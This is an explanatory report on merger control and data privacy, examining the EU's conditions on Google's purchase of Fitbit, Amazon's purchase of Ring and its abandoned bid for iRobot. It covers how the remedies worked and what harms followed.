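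A good argument for the narrower approach is that an authority must say who would be harmed in a particular market and how, which gives the companies a specific claim to answer and a court a specific claim to check. "Strengthening an ecosystem" could describe almost any successful purchase by Google. The Commission also considered links between markets in all three of its concerns: from health data to advertising, from Fitbit to other companies' health apps, and from Android phones to watches.

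A market-by-market review can miss small advantages that add up. A purchase might make users slightly less likely to leave each of Google's phones, watches, maps and health services. Each effect might be too small to count as harm, but together they could make it much harder for a rival to attract those users. The Commission did not try to assess such combined effects for Fitbit. It came closer to doing so in 2023, when it blocked Booking's purchase of eTraveli.

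### What other authorities decided

All 15 EU countries that voted on a draft of the decision supported the Commission's three concerns, according to the European Commission's *Opinion of the Advisory Committee on Mergers* (2020). Only 11 agreed that Google's promise to keep Fitbit data out of its advertising was sufficient, while two disagreed and two abstained. Eleven voted in favour of clearing the deal, three voted against and one abstained. The committee's opinion does not bind the Commission.

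The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) was more sceptical. In June 2020 it had warned that Google might limit rival watchmakers' access to Android and other Google products, as Privacy International noted. It also feared that Google and Apple would come to control watches as they already controlled phones, according to Wolters Kluwer. On 22 December, five days after the EU clearance, the ACCC rejected commitments similar to those the European Commission had accepted. It doubted that anyone could monitor and enforce such long-term promises in Australia. Andrea Coscelli, the head of the UK's competition authority, also criticised the commitments.

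Japan's Fair Trade Commission accepted similar commitments in January 2021. The deal fell below Japan's notification thresholds, but the commission reviewed it anyway because the price was high and the deal was likely to affect Japanese consumers.

Google completed the purchase on 14 January 2021, while the Australian and American inquiries were still open. In Australia, companies did not yet have to wait for clearance. In the United States, the waiting period had ended without a challenge, but the Justice Department said it had not reached a decision and was still investigating.

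Neither the ACCC nor the Justice Department is known to have taken Google to court over the purchase, and Google still owns Fitbit. The ACCC had three years from completion to ask a court to order a sale, so that option lapsed in January 2024. The Justice Department faces no such deadline, as the FTC's late challenge to the Instagram purchase shows, but it has published no findings on Fitbit. Outsiders cannot tell whether it judged the deal harmless, relied on the commitments Google had made elsewhere, or doubted it could win.

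## The Google–Fitbit remedies and how they have worked

To get the European Commission's approval, Google promised to keep Fitbit's health data out of its advertising business, to let outside health apps keep reading that data for free, and to keep Android phones working properly with rival watches. These commitments, annexed to the Commission's decision, took effect on 17 December 2020 and last ten years.

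### The advertising ban and the data silo

Google may not use people's body measurements "in or for Google Ads". The measurements include pulse, sleep, weight, exercise and nutrition, whether a sensor recorded them or the user typed them into the health app. The ban also covers anything Google derives from these measurements about an identifiable person, and the location a device records during tracked exercise. It does not cover the location that other apps on the same watch collect. The Commission reasoned that Google could have launched those apps on watches without buying Fitbit, and that it already got more location data from phones.

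The ban applies to Google's own watches as well as Fitbit's, including models that did not exist in 2020. It protects users in the EU, the UK, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Someone from elsewhere qualifies after using the health app from an IP address in those countries for more than 30 days in a row. Anyone who has met this test since the commitments began is covered, so an American student who uses the app throughout a term in Madrid appears to keep the protection after going home.

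The commitments define "Google Ads" more broadly than the product of that name, as any present or future Google service that sells, places or measures search or display advertising. The definition covers Gmail and YouTube adverts, Google Analytics, and any advertising business that Fitbit might start. Google also may not knowingly send the data to another company to get it back for advertising.

To enforce the ban, Google must keep the data in a silo, a restricted store separate from any data its advertising services can reach. It must approve each employee's access to the store, record the employee's name, role, reason and date of access, and confirm that the employee does not report to anyone in advertising. When a Google service needs the data, Google records which types it can read, why, where it keeps copies and when it will delete them. The copies remain under the same restrictions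 as the store.

An independent monitoring trustee checks these records twice a year. If the access log lists 212 people but Google has approvals for only 211, the trustee can identify the person without an approval and ask about them. Google produces the logs itself, so under an early version of the commitments the trustee had to rely on Google's software. After other companies commented, Google agreed to let the trustee also examine how the logs are generated. Even accurate logs record only who had access to the data, not how an engineer later used what they learned from it.

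Google must also let European users decide whether its other services, such as Search, Maps and YouTube, may use their body measurements. This choice does not cover health services, shared infrastructure, fraud prevention or legal requests. The advertising ban applies even to users who would agree to targeted adverts.

### One heart-rate reading in Lyon and one in Ohio

Suppose Claire, who lives in Lyon, and Daniel, who lives in Ohio and has never spent long in Europe, both wear a Fitbit. Each device records a pulse of 118 at 3 a.m. The table shows how the EU commitments treat possible uses of each reading. Privacy law may still apply where the commitments contain no rule.

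| Use of the reading | Claire | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Google shows it in the health app | Allowed, no separate choice required | Not addressed |
| Google uses it to choose an advert | Barred, even with her consent | Not addressed |
| YouTube uses it to recommend a relaxation video | Allowed if she agrees | Not addressed |
| An outside sleep app reads it | Google must allow this for free if she consents | The same, if the app is also available in Europe |
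| The sleep app uses it for personalised adverts or credit checks | Barred | Barred |
| Google uses it to price health insurance | Not barred, and unclear whether she gets a choice | Not addressed |
| Google trains an advertising model on it | Barred | Not addressed |
| Google trains a health model on it | Allowed, no separate choice required | Not addressed |
| Google trains a general-purpose AI model on it | Probably allowed only if she agrees | Not addressed |
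| Google's advertising system uses a health model that learned from it to make predictions about other people | No specific rule | Not addressed |

When the deal closed, the Google executive Rick Osterloh said the company would implement the commitments globally, according to ChannelLife Australia. Google's *Treating your health data with the care it deserves* repeats the advertising promise without limiting it to Europe. But the European Commission cannot enforce that promise for Daniel. The Commission considered it proportionate to limit the commitment to Europe because advertising markets are mostly national or divided along language lines.

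Bourreau and colleagues feared the use of Fitbit data in insurance more than its use in advertising. Google does not have to offer users a choice about data use in services whose main purpose is health care, and it could argue that health insurance is one of them.

The rules on AI training depend on what the model is for. The commitments let Google give its staff access to the silo for research and product development, so it can train a health model on Claire's reading without asking her. Google should let her choose whether the reading is used to train a general-purpose model, because the commitments treat algorithms as Google services. Google might reply that such a model is shared infrastructure, which is exempt.

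Google asks for more consent than the commitments require. According to its *FAQs on privacy*, updated in May 2026, Google does not use people's conversations with the AI in its health app to train the underlying generative models unless they separately agree to take part in research. Google removes names and other direct identifiers from research data, and may use the data to develop products for businesses. The commitments cover only data about identifiable people, which excludes truly anonymous data, but a long record of someone's pulse can remain identifiable even after their name is removed.

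The last row of the table describes what the Commission called "algorithm contamination", in which an advertising system benefits from a model that another part of Google trained on protected data. Advertisers still could not use a prediction about Claire that Google derived from her tracker reading. But the model might help Google guess which people without a tracker sleep badly, and those guesses are not measurements from their bodies.

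Several companies raised this problem during the review. The Commission accepted Google's estimate that the effect on its ad targeting would be very small, though the public version of the decision omits the figure. It also accepted that preventing the effect would be burdensome and error-prone, and concluded that a specific ban would be disproportionate. Google's estimate used YouTube as its example and was based on how much weight its systems gave to different signals in 2020, so it is a poor guide to what Google could do with newer models trained on wearable data, such as SensorLM.

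### What Google owes app developers and rival watchmakers

Google must give outside apps free access to the health data that Fitbit already shared through its Web API, if the user consents. The apps must serve a health or fitness purpose, ask for no more data than they need and keep it secure. Google first offered this access for five years and only for European users' data, then extended it to ten years and to users worldwide after other companies objected. The Commission wanted to give startups time to find their own sources of data.

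A new type of data can join the list if at least three of the five largest other makers of wrist-worn devices (in 2020, Apple, Xiaomi, Huawei, Samsung and Garmin) offer it to developers for free. If Apple, Samsung and Garmin all shared a stress score, for example, Google would normally have to share its own within a year of reporting this to the trustee. But Google can withhold data that it shows only to paying subscribers, so it could keep a new measurement from developers by putting it in the premium plan.

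The commitments list the phone functions that must keep working with rival watches, including Bluetooth connections, notifications, text messages, calls, location and music control. Google must not make these functions work worse for other companies' watches than for its own. It also must not evade this duty by showing alarming warnings or by attaching conditions to an app store listing. It may still build features that work only with its own watches, as long as they do not interfere with rival watches.

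### The trustee, arbitration and the end date

The European Commission approved the London branch of the Dutch bank ING as trustee on 13 January 2021, the day before the deal closed, according to its *Monitoring Trustee in Case M.9660*. The trustee must appoint a technical expert to help inspect data systems, and Google pays both. The trustee has access to any Google records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. It reports to the Commission every six months and may share its reports with the Irish data-protection authority.

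App developers and watchmakers can also enforce their rights themselves. A developer who loses access writes to Google and the trustee. If the matter isn't settled within 15 working days, the developer can go to arbitration in London. Once the developer makes a plausible case, Google must disprove it. The arbitrators can order provisional access within a month of their appointment and normally give a final ruling within six months. Some companies told the Commission that even this fast procedure was too slow, and a developer with little money might close before winning.

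If Claire suspects that Google used her pulse to choose an advert, she can write to the trustee or the Commission, but she cannot start an arbitration. The Commission can fine Google for a breach. If Google broke one of its main promises, the clearance would also cease to apply.

All the commitments expire in December 2030. In the final year, the Commission may extend the advertising ban and the silo by up to ten more years if it can justify doing so. It cannot extend users' choice over Search, Maps and YouTube, or the duties to developers and watchmakers. The Commission rejected requests for a permanent ban as disproportionate in such a fast-changing industry. Google can ask for changes before 2030, but only in exceptional circumstances.

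### From Fitbit accounts to Google Health

When the deal closed, Fitbit users had Fitbit accounts, and the commitments kept the data in those accounts separate from Google's own data stores. Google has required new users to sign up with a Google account since 2023, according to BGR's *Your Fitbit App Is About To Completely Change*. Existing users had until 2 February 2026 to move (Fitbit (2025)), but Google later extended the deadline to 19 May and said it would start deleting data on 15 July for users who had not moved.

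The commitments allow this move, because data that arrives in a Google account has to go into the silo. But the move changed how the data is protected. Fitbit's records used to sit in a different system, and now that they sit inside Google, Claire depends on Google's access controls and the trustee's checks. Users who disliked this could download their data and leave, but they could not keep using the service with a Fitbit account.

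The Fitbit app became Google Health on 19 May 2026. Google says it still keeps the advertising promise, but the app now handles information that the 2020 commitments do not clearly cover. Some users can connect hospital records, which seem to fall outside the binding definition because they are neither collected by a Google or Fitbit sensor nor typed in by the user. Readings imported from another company's device may fall outside it for the same reason. Google's public promise refers more broadly to "health and wellness data", but the Commission can enforce only the commitments.

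Google also personalises some promotions for its own products based on how people use its devices and health services. An email about a discounted tracker is not obviously search or display advertising, so the commitments may not prevent Google from using health data to decide who receives it.

### Testing the new API against the promise of free access

In March 2026 Google launched the Google Health API, which replaces the Fitbit Web API. Google announced on Fitbit's developer site that the old API would stop working on 30 October, a month later than it had planned, then at the last moment moved the date to 2 November. Validic, a company that passes readings from wearables to other businesses, marked the changeover as complete that day in *Fitbit Is Becoming Google Health API* (2026). The Web API named in the commitments has therefore closed four years before the duty to provide access ends.

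Closing the Fitbit Web API was not in itself a breach, because Google may instead provide access through another Google interface with at least substantially similar functions. The March version of the new interface lacked food logs and heart-rhythm recordings, but Google added both in May, while the old interface was still running (Google (2026)). Developers can now read detailed data from throughout the day by default, whereas before they had to apply for it.

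The new consent rule is also compatible with the text of the commitments, which always made access depend on users' consent and do not prevent Google from asking for it again. Developers can still lose users, because permissions given under the old system do not carry over and everyone who had connected an app to Fitbit had to agree again (Google). If 600 of an app's 1,000 Fitbit users agreed, the app would lose access to the data of the other 400, even though Google had refused no one. An app can recover the missing readings if a user reconnects later.

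The commitments expressly permit a mandatory security assessment, which might look like a charge for access, if the developer pays an outside assessor and not Google. According to Google's *App verification*, the assessment costs $500 to $4,500 and developers must repeat it every year. At $4,500, it costs 45 cents per user for an app with 10,000 users and $22.50 per user for an app with 200. The cost per user is therefore higher for small developers, whom the Commission most wanted to protect.

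The commitments include no provision on user limits, but Google allows an app only 100 users until it passes verification. Google can defend this as a safety measure, because the commitments give rights only to apps that meet its privacy and security requirements, and an unverified app might not meet them. Google already had a 100-user threshold for checks on its older Google Fit interfaces. The defence is weaker if an app meets every requirement and stays at 100 users only because Google or the assessor has not finished checking it.

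Such delays occurred in 2026. Validic warned its clients in August that they could not complete all the steps if they waited until September, since the assessment alone could take six weeks and could not start until Google had finished its own check. Google's guidance also changed several times. Google made allowances by postponing the shutdown, and by late October it was lifting the 100-user limit for Validic clients that had passed Google's check but were still waiting for the assessment.

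A reported pause in admissions is harder to reconcile with the promise. Budhraja (2026) reports in *Fitbit Web API Shutdown* that on 13 October Google's release notes included a notice that it was "not onboarding new projects at this time". The notice was gone by 29 October. Budhraja writes for Sahha, which sells another way of obtaining health data, and does not establish how many developers Google turned away. But if Google refused an eligible developer access to the new interface just before closing the old one, that developer would have had a reasonable complaint. Developers could read some of the data from users' phones instead, but that requires a mobile app, and Google committed to providing access through its online interface.

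This partly bears out a fear that smaller rivals had in 2020, though it does not prove a breach. They complained that Google's promises might not stop it from shutting off access later, according to White (2020), in *EU green-lights Google’s $2.1 billion bid to buy Fitbit*. Google did not shut off access, but for several months its timetable determined which apps could keep their users.

### What the public can check

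Anyone can read the commitments, see what the new API offers and test whether a Garmin watch shows messages from an Android phone, but only Google, the trustee and the authorities can inspect the silo. The trustee should have delivered about eleven regular reports by now, but the commitments do not require anyone to publish them, and arbitration is confidential. Public records of a trustee's finding, a formal complaint or a Commission penalty are hard to find. That could mean Google has complied, or that any problems were settled in private.

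Researchers could try an experiment like the one Iqbal and colleagues ran with Alexa, giving new accounts different health data and comparing the adverts they receive. A clear difference would give the trustee a strong reason to investigate. Finding no difference would be less informative, because new accounts have little other data to combine with the health data.

The German competition authority also relied on the remedy when it left Fitbit out of a separate set of Google data commitments. PYMNTS reports that it did so because the EU merger conditions already covered Fitbit. If the data silo fails, German users lack a second safeguard they might otherwise have had.

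### Would a prohibition have worked better?

The best argument for the commitments is that, in one respect, they restrict Google more than blocking the deal would have. If the Commission had blocked it, Google could have launched its own watch and used pulse readings for advertising with users' consent. Régibeau believed Google would have entered the market anyway. Because Google bought Fitbit under these conditions, the ban on using such data for advertising also covers the Pixel Watch.

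The deal also had some benefits, as Fitbit owners kept a working service and developers gained more detailed data. Fitbit was struggling in 2019 and might otherwise have closed or sold itself to another platform. It is less clear that customers gained overall, because Fitbit's yearly sales fell sharply under Google and nobody knows how it would have done on its own.

A prohibition is much easier to enforce than the data silo, because anyone can see whether Google owns Fitbit. The silo requires ten years of access records, audits and expert judgment about software that keeps changing. The Commission must trust a process that outsiders cannot see. Google bears most of the expense, but the Commission must read the reports and be ready to act on them. Australia's authority rejected similar commitments because of such doubts but did not block the purchase, so Australian users were left with Google's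 public promise.

Drafters of commitments also have to guess what a company might do with data years later. The 2020 commitments deal well with the advertising business of that year and cover future watches and new types of measurement. They deal poorly with AI models that learn from one group of people and make predictions about another, although companies warned the Commission about this at the time. Prohibiting the merger would have kept Fitbit's archive and users away from Google for any purpose, including those the drafters did not foresee.

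Enforcement also gets harder as the companies merge. In 2021 the Commission could plausibly have threatened to undo the purchase, because Fitbit still had its own accounts, app and developer interface. Google has since replaced all three. The Commission can still credibly threaten a fine, but separating Fitbit again would mean rebuilding much of the company.

The commitments do not require Google to delete the protected data when they expire. Google keeps readings until the user deletes them or leaves the service, so a pulse reading that a Fitbit recorded in 2021 may still be in the user's account in December 2030. Unless the Commission extends the ban, only privacy law and Google's public promise would then keep that reading and all later ones out of its advertising business.

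## Amazon's purchase of Ring and its failed bid for iRobot

Amazon bought Ring, which makes video doorbells and home security cameras, in 2018 without any known conditions. By comparison, Google accepted ten years of conditions to buy Fitbit. In 2022 Amazon agreed to buy iRobot, the maker of the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, but it abandoned the deal in January 2024 after the European Commission objected. Critics of lenient merger control point to Ring's privacy scandals, while critics of strict control point to iRobot's later bankruptcy.

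### Why Amazon wanted Ring

Amazon first invested in Ring in 2016 through its Alexa Fund, which backs companies that work with voice technology, according to ChannelNews' *Amazon Ring Acquisition Complete, Drops Doorbell Prices*. It announced on 27 February 2018 that it would buy Ring, and completed the purchase in April. Amazon did not disclose the price at first. *Amazon Acquires Ring Video Doorbell Startup* (Kopytoff, 2018) cited a report of more than $1.2 billion, but Bloomberg's *Amazon Bought Ring for Market Position Despite Internal Concerns* later put it at $839 million.

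In July 2020, the House Judiciary Committee published some of Amazon's emails about the deal as part of an investigation into large technology platforms. In December 2017, Amazon's head of devices, Dave Limp, had given Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, three options: buy Ring, join its next funding round, or wait and watch. Bezos replied within hours that he would buy Ring immediately. He wrote that "we're buying market position -- not technology" and called that position very valuable. Another executive thought the position might be worth paying for because a market leader is hard to catch.

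Rob Stites, who worked on Amazon's hardware supply chain, had recommended copying Ring's products instead of buying the company. He wrote in November 2017 that Amazon could easily build better hardware on a more secure system at a much lower cost, and that he would be "shocked" if Ring's security did not need major work. But the executives planning the deal wanted to change as little as possible, so as not to slow Ring down. Stites warned that Amazon would then have to fix problems slowly and painfully as they arose.

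The emails suggest that Amazon could have competed with Ring instead of buying it. Amazon had also bought Blink, another maker of home cameras, in 2017, according to SOMO's *Ready to Roomba*, so the Ring deal combined two competing product lines. An authority could have used this evidence to argue that the deal would reduce competition, but the argument had gaps. Stites described what Amazon could build, not what it had decided to build, and the FTC later lost its case over Meta's purchase of Within because of that difference. Amazon also had a competitor in Google's Nest, which sold home cameras.

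In the emails that Bloomberg quotes, no one discusses what Amazon would do with Ring's recordings. SOMO cites another document from the House investigation, in which Amazon executives stressed that "Two senses matter- eyes and ears". That remark fits a plan to put cameras and microphones in homes, but it does not show a plan for the data.

### What American merger review did

The $839 million deal was far above the US notification threshold, so the companies had to file unless an exemption applied. The deal closed about six weeks after it was announced, which left time for the 30-day waiting period. The agencies did not challenge it, and there is no public sign that they issued a Second Request.

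The agencies publish the names of companies whose waiting period they end early. The FTC's *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2018) has no entry for Amazon and Ring from 1 to 26 March. The waiting period may have run out, or the agencies may have ended it after that, but neither would show whether anyone considered the recordings.

U.S. merger filings must include certain documents in which executives assess a deal's effect on competition, so the agencies may have seen some of the emails two years before the public did. If so, the agencies never explained why the emails did not worry them.

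### Spying by staff and attacks on accounts

In May 2023 the FTC sued Ring for failing to protect its customers' videos, and Ring settled. No court tested the allegations in the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), but its dates help to separate Ring's conduct before the sale to Amazon from its conduct afterwards.

According to the FTC, every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could watch any customer's videos until September 2017, whether or not their work required it. From June to August that year, one employee watched thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". A colleague reported him, but a supervisor at first told her it was normal for an engineer to look at so many accounts.

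Ring tightened staff access to customers' videos in stages. The FTC alleges that it made some of the changes in February 2018 to appeal to potential buyers, so the prospect of a sale seems to have improved privacy. But employees continued to abuse their access after the sale. In May 2018 an employee gave a customer's former husband information about her recordings. According to a whistleblower, another employee gave people Ring devices between March 2018 and September 2019 and secretly watched their videos. Until February 2019, Ring did not generally require a customer's consent before staff could view private videos.

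Hackers also attacked Ring accounts by trying passwords stolen from other websites, since many people reuse passwords. Ring suffered such attacks in 2017 and 2018, and outside researchers warned it about the weakness. Ring did not offer a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, until May 2019, and fewer than 2% of customers used it that year. Between January 2019 and March 2020, attackers compromised the devices of more than 55,000 American customers. Some spoke through the cameras to threaten families or shout racist abuse at children, according to the FTC.

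The FTC also alleges that after April 2018, the month Amazon completed the purchase, Ring could have used a system for managing the risk of such attacks but did not adopt it. The date suggests the system was Amazon's, though the FTC does not say so in the complaint.

Ring (2023) denied breaking the law and said it had dealt with the problems itself well before the FTC's inquiry. It had made the second login check mandatory in 2020, and in 2021 it offered end-to-end encryption, which prevents Ring from viewing a video. These changes support Ring's claim that it had improved, but they came after most of the attacks.

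Ring paid $5.8 million, and the FTC later sent 117,044 customers refunds averaging about $48. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) requires Ring to run a privacy and security programme for 20 years and have outsiders assess it every two years. Ring also had to delete recordings from before March 2018 that staff had reviewed for research, and any AI models developed from them unless deleting a model was technically infeasible. The Google–Fitbit commitments have no equivalent rule for models already trained on protected data.

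### Police requests, face recognition and neighbourhood searches

Ring worked with the police before Amazon bought it. When the sale closed, the companies cited a pilot programme with the Los Angeles police in crediting Ring doorbells with reducing burglaries by as much as 55% in some neighbourhoods (Jacob, 2018, *Amazon and Ring Close Acquisition*). Under Amazon, this police work became a national programme, and by 2022 more than 2,000 American police and fire departments had joined Neighbors, Ring's app for sharing local safety alerts, where police could ask residents for footage.

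Residents could refuse those requests, but Ring had also given footage to police without the owners' consent, according to Engadget's *Amazon settles lawsuit with FTC over Ring doorbell privacy concerns*. Amazon told a senator in 2022 that it had done this 11 times that year, in what it considered emergencies. Ring ended police requests through Neighbors in January 2024, then reintroduced a version of them in 2025 with the police-equipment company Axon.

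In December 2025 Ring introduced Familiar Faces in the United States. A camera's owner can name up to 50 people, and the app then reports which of them is at the door. The feature is off by default. To recognise these people, the software also has to examine the faces of couriers, neighbours and other bystanders, who have not agreed to it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that this could violate state biometric privacy laws, and Senator Edward Markey urged Amazon to abandon the plan. Ring did not offer the feature in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, which have laws restricting such uses of face data.

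Another feature, Search Party, helps find lost dogs. When someone reports a missing dog in the Ring app, software checks nearby outdoor cameras for a match. Ring turned this search on by default, but the camera's owner decides whether to share a matching video. After Ring advertised Search Party during the Super Bowl in February 2026, critics warned that a similar system could look for people. Days later, Ring and Flock Safety, which sells licence-plate cameras to police, cancelled a plan to let Flock's police customers request Ring footage. Ring said the project would have taken more time and resources than expected.

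### Which harms came from the purchase?

| Practice | Before the sale | Under Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Staff watching private videos | Almost unrestricted until September 2017, then gradually tightened | Further incidents; customers' consent generally required from February 2019 |
| Training software on customers' videos without clear consent | Until January 2018 | Not alleged by the FTC |
| Weak protection against stolen passwords | Attacks in 2017 | More than 55,000 American customers affected in 2019 and early 2020 |
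| Links with police | Local pilot programme | National programme |
| Face recognition for camera owners | Not offered | Familiar Faces, from 2025 |
| Searching a neighbourhood's cameras | Not offered | Search Party, from 2025 |

The worst known spying by Ring staff happened in 2017, before the purchase, so the purchase did not cause it. Fortune (2023) notes that many of the other violations in the FTC's case also predate the sale. Amazon bears more responsibility for the later attacks on accounts, because Stites had warned it about Ring's security and it could afford to fix the problem. An independent Ring might have been just as slow to act, since the FTC alleges that Ring's managers had long ignored security when it got in the way of growth.

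Ring might also have added face recognition without Amazon. Google's Nest cameras and Anker's Eufy cameras had it before Ring did, and Anker is an electronics company, not a platform like Amazon.

Amazon's ownership probably mattered more for the size of the camera network. Ring cut its prices when the deal closed. In Australia, its basic doorbell went from $199 to $149, according to ChannelNews. Customers benefited and installed more cameras. Chen and colleagues' model predicts a price cut like this when a buyer wants data, but a wealthy owner may also cut prices just to win customers. By 2023, Ring and Blink together had 30–40% of the British market for smart home security, according to the CMA's *Anticipated acquisition by Amazon.com, Inc of iRobot Corporation* (2023).

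A neighbourhood search becomes much more powerful as the camera network grows. Suppose a lost dog walks past 20 houses, and any Ring camera it passes would recognise it. The chance that at least one camera sees the dog is 33% if 2% of houses have one, and 88% if 10% do. The same is true when the search is for a person. Dividing the cameras among many small networks that could not search one another's recordings would make them less useful to dog owners but also less dangerous to bystanders.

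Conditions like those on Fitbit would have done little to prevent the practices in the table. A ban on using Ring videos for Amazon's advertising would not have stopped an employee from watching a bedroom camera, a hacker from taking one over, or the police from obtaining footage. An authority could have required better security, but only by treating poor security as a competition problem or going beyond the purpose of merger control.

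### The offer for iRobot and the maps of homes

On 4 August 2022, Amazon agreed to buy iRobot for $1.7 billion in cash. Many Roombas map the rooms they clean so that they can navigate and owners can send them to a particular room. Critics feared that Amazon would add these floor plans to its shopping records, Alexa recordings and Ring videos. Twenty campaign groups warned American regulators that Amazon might sell Roombas "at or near a loss" to collect more personal data, according to Silicon UK's *Amazon’s $1.7bn iRobot Acquisition Cleared By UK’s CMA* (2023). Foxglove, the Balanced Economy Project, SOMO and the Open Markets Institute (2023) told the European Commission that the deal would give Amazon a dominant position in smart home devices.

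Before clearing the deal in June 2023, the CMA considered whether Amazon could weaken competing smart-home systems by withholding iRobot's maps from them. Those competitors did not describe the maps as important to their plans, and other makers of robot vacuums had similar mapping technology. Amazon's internal documents showed that it preferred other ways of drawing floor plans because they would reach more homes.

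Some documents, however, described how robots could help a smart-home system understand the layout of a home and offer more personal services. The CMA accepted that this might be valuable, but concluded that the benefit in the UK would be small because few people there owned a robot vacuum. Only $11 million of iRobot's $1.2 billion in sales in 2022 came from the UK. The finding therefore applies much less to the United States, where iRobot was far stronger.

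Privacy International and a few others also raised concerns about Amazon combining people's data. The CMA considered these concerns only as far as the data might affect Amazon's competitors and, through them, consumers.

### Amazon's own robot and its shop

The CMA found stronger evidence that the deal would remove a future competitor. Amazon had been working on its own advanced robot vacuum since 2020. It began considering a purchase of iRobot in November 2021 and ended talks about developing its own robot in July 2022, a month before it signed the deal. Amazon said it had lost interest in the project for other reasons, but the CMA concluded from internal documents that it had pursued both options intending to choose one. The deal resembled a reverse killer acquisition, in which a buyer drops its own competing product and acquires a rival instead. The CMA cleared it anyway because Ecovacs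 and Eufy each sold more robot vacuums in Britain than iRobot.

The remaining concern was Amazon's shop, which accounted for about three-quarters of British robot-vacuum sales. The first product below the ads made up 20–30% of purchases that followed a search for "robot vacuum cleaner". Amazon could therefore hurt competitors by moving their products down the page.

The CMA's figures help explain why it doubted that Amazon would hide competitors' robot vacuums. Amazon earned a 15% fee on other sellers' robot vacuums and would earn 20–30% on each iRobot machine after the merger. On a £300 robot, that is £45 against about £75, so hiding a competitor's robot would pay only if more than 60% of its lost customers bought an iRobot instead. That was unlikely, since iRobot accounted for only 10–20% of Amazon's robot-vacuum sales in Britain by value. If each extra iRobot sale also brought Amazon data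 worth £15, the share needed would fall to 50%, which is still high. Amazon would also lose advertising revenue from the companies it hid.

### What the European Commission objected to

The Commission opened an in-depth investigation in July 2023 with a separate concern about data. According to the announcement republished by IEU Monitoring (2023), it feared that iRobot's data would help Amazon rank products and target adverts in ways other online marketplaces could not match. Data played a smaller role in the Statement of Objections, the formal preliminary case against the deal that the Commission sent Amazon in November.

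| Concern | July 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Competing robot makers' access to Amazon's shop | Main concern | Main objection, covering France, Germany, Italy and Spain |
| Their access to Alexa | Separate concern, covering technical connections and the "Works with Alexa" label | Mentioned only as a label Amazon might withhold |
| Data about iRobot's users | Possible advantage for Amazon's marketplace and advertising | One of the gains that might lead Amazon to favour iRobot |

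The European Commission's *Commission sends Amazon Statement of Objections over proposed acquisition of iRobot* (2023) does not explain the change, and the Statement is confidential. The Commission may have found too little evidence for the concern about data, or may have decided it did not need to raise it. The public summary contains no objection to Amazon owning maps of people's homes. It mentions the data only as a small factor in whether Amazon would profit from hiding competitors.

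The Commission and the CMA disagreed about Amazon's incentive to favour iRobot, but they were looking at different countries. Several other European countries had much larger robot-vacuum markets than Britain, so Amazon had more to gain there. Investors had not expected the Commission's objections. iRobot's shares rose 34% on a report that the Commission would approve the deal without conditions, then fell 17% when it sent its Statement of Objections (Wessling, 2023, *EU says Amazon, iRobot merger ‘may restrict competition’*).

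Amazon argued its case at a closed hearing in December but offered no commitments by the January deadline. The companies cancelled the deal on 29 January 2024, before the Commission reached a decision. The FTC had not gone to court, so it never had to prove the "significant concerns" about competition that it said its own investigation had found. It said it had also looked at the associated effects on consumer privacy.

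### Did the review destroy iRobot?

iRobot filed for bankruptcy on 14 December 2025, and its main manufacturer, the Chinese company Picea, took it over the following month. Some of iRobot's former leaders were frustrated by the outcome, according to CE Pro's *iRobot Bankruptcy Sees Ownership of Robotics Pioneer Handed Over to Supplier* (2025). On their side of the argument, the review kept iRobot waiting for almost 18 months and then ended its chance of a wealthy owner.

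iRobot's debts are the best evidence that the delay did damage. In July 2023, while waiting for approval, iRobot borrowed $200 million from the investment firm Carlyle to keep operating, and Amazon cut its offer to $1.4 billion. After the deal collapsed, iRobot announced that it would dismiss almost a third of its staff. Carlyle later sold the debt, then about $191 million, to a Picea subsidiary, and iRobot owed Picea itself about $161 million more, according to Bloomberg Law's *Carlyle Sells Debt of Roomba Maker as Bankruptcy Risks Loom* (2025). Picea then exchanged its claims for full ownership (ElevenFlo's *iRobot Corporation*). The loan that had carried iRobot through the review thus helped Picea take control, and the shareholders, whom Amazon had offered more than a billion dollars, got nothing.

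There is also good evidence that iRobot was already in trouble. Its sales fell by about a quarter in 2022, before the Commission opened its in-depth investigation. In May 2023 the two companies told the CMA that iRobot was losing market share, its finances were getting worse and it was behind competitors in adding home-monitoring features. They had a reason to emphasise this, because an authority worries less about the purchase of a weak company, but the sales figures support their account. Manufacturing Dive also links the bankruptcy to a several-year market downturn. New American tariffs in 2025 then raised the cost of robots iRobot imported from Vietnam.

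These explanations are compatible. iRobot's weakness shows that the review was not the only cause of its bankruptcy, but the review could still have contributed, because that weakness was why iRobot needed rescuing. Amazon's money would almost certainly have kept iRobot out of bankruptcy in the short term. If iRobot's products, including the Roomba, had kept losing money, Amazon might have discontinued them, as it did its Halo tracker.

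The outcome was also not a complete failure. iRobot still had 42% of the American robot-vacuum market when it filed for bankruptcy, according to *Roomba bites the dust* (Liebergall, 2025), and said that its existing products and customer service would continue. But Picea also sells robot vacuums, so a competitor still ended up owning the Roomba. Picea got the floor plans too. It has no shopping and advertising business like Amazon's to combine them with, though some customers may trust a Chinese owner less.

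### What the two cases can teach

Neither case can settle whether authorities should clear or oppose such deals, because nobody can observe how Ring would have developed without Amazon or how iRobot would have developed under its ownership. If the agencies had blocked the Ring deal, Amazon might have expanded Blink or built its own doorbell, as Stites suggested. Bystanders would then have passed two companies' cameras instead of one company's larger network. Whether they would have had more privacy depends on how each company would have treated the recordings.

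The iRobot case shows how hard it is to predict what would happen without a merger. The CMA thought Amazon would probably have launched its own robot vacuum if the deal had not gone ahead. But Amazon still had not done so when iRobot went bankrupt, almost two years after the deal collapsed. The forecast may have been right when the CMA made it, since Amazon had stopped the project while planning the purchase and later cut spending on devices. Still, customers did not get the extra competitor that would have been the main benefit of keeping the companies apart.

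iRobot is also a poor test of opposing a deal over data, because the formal objection concerned Amazon's shop. Amazon could have offered to treat competing robots equally there, and the Commission might have accepted. The case therefore does not prove that the only choices were an unconditional clearance and iRobot's eventual bankruptcy.

Other laws can correct some of the harm after a merger is cleared. The FTC, for example, made Ring delete videos and improve its security. But it acted five years after the sale, when strangers had already spoken to children through Ring's cameras, and its order let Amazon keep the camera network.

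## Whether privacy and platform law fill the gap

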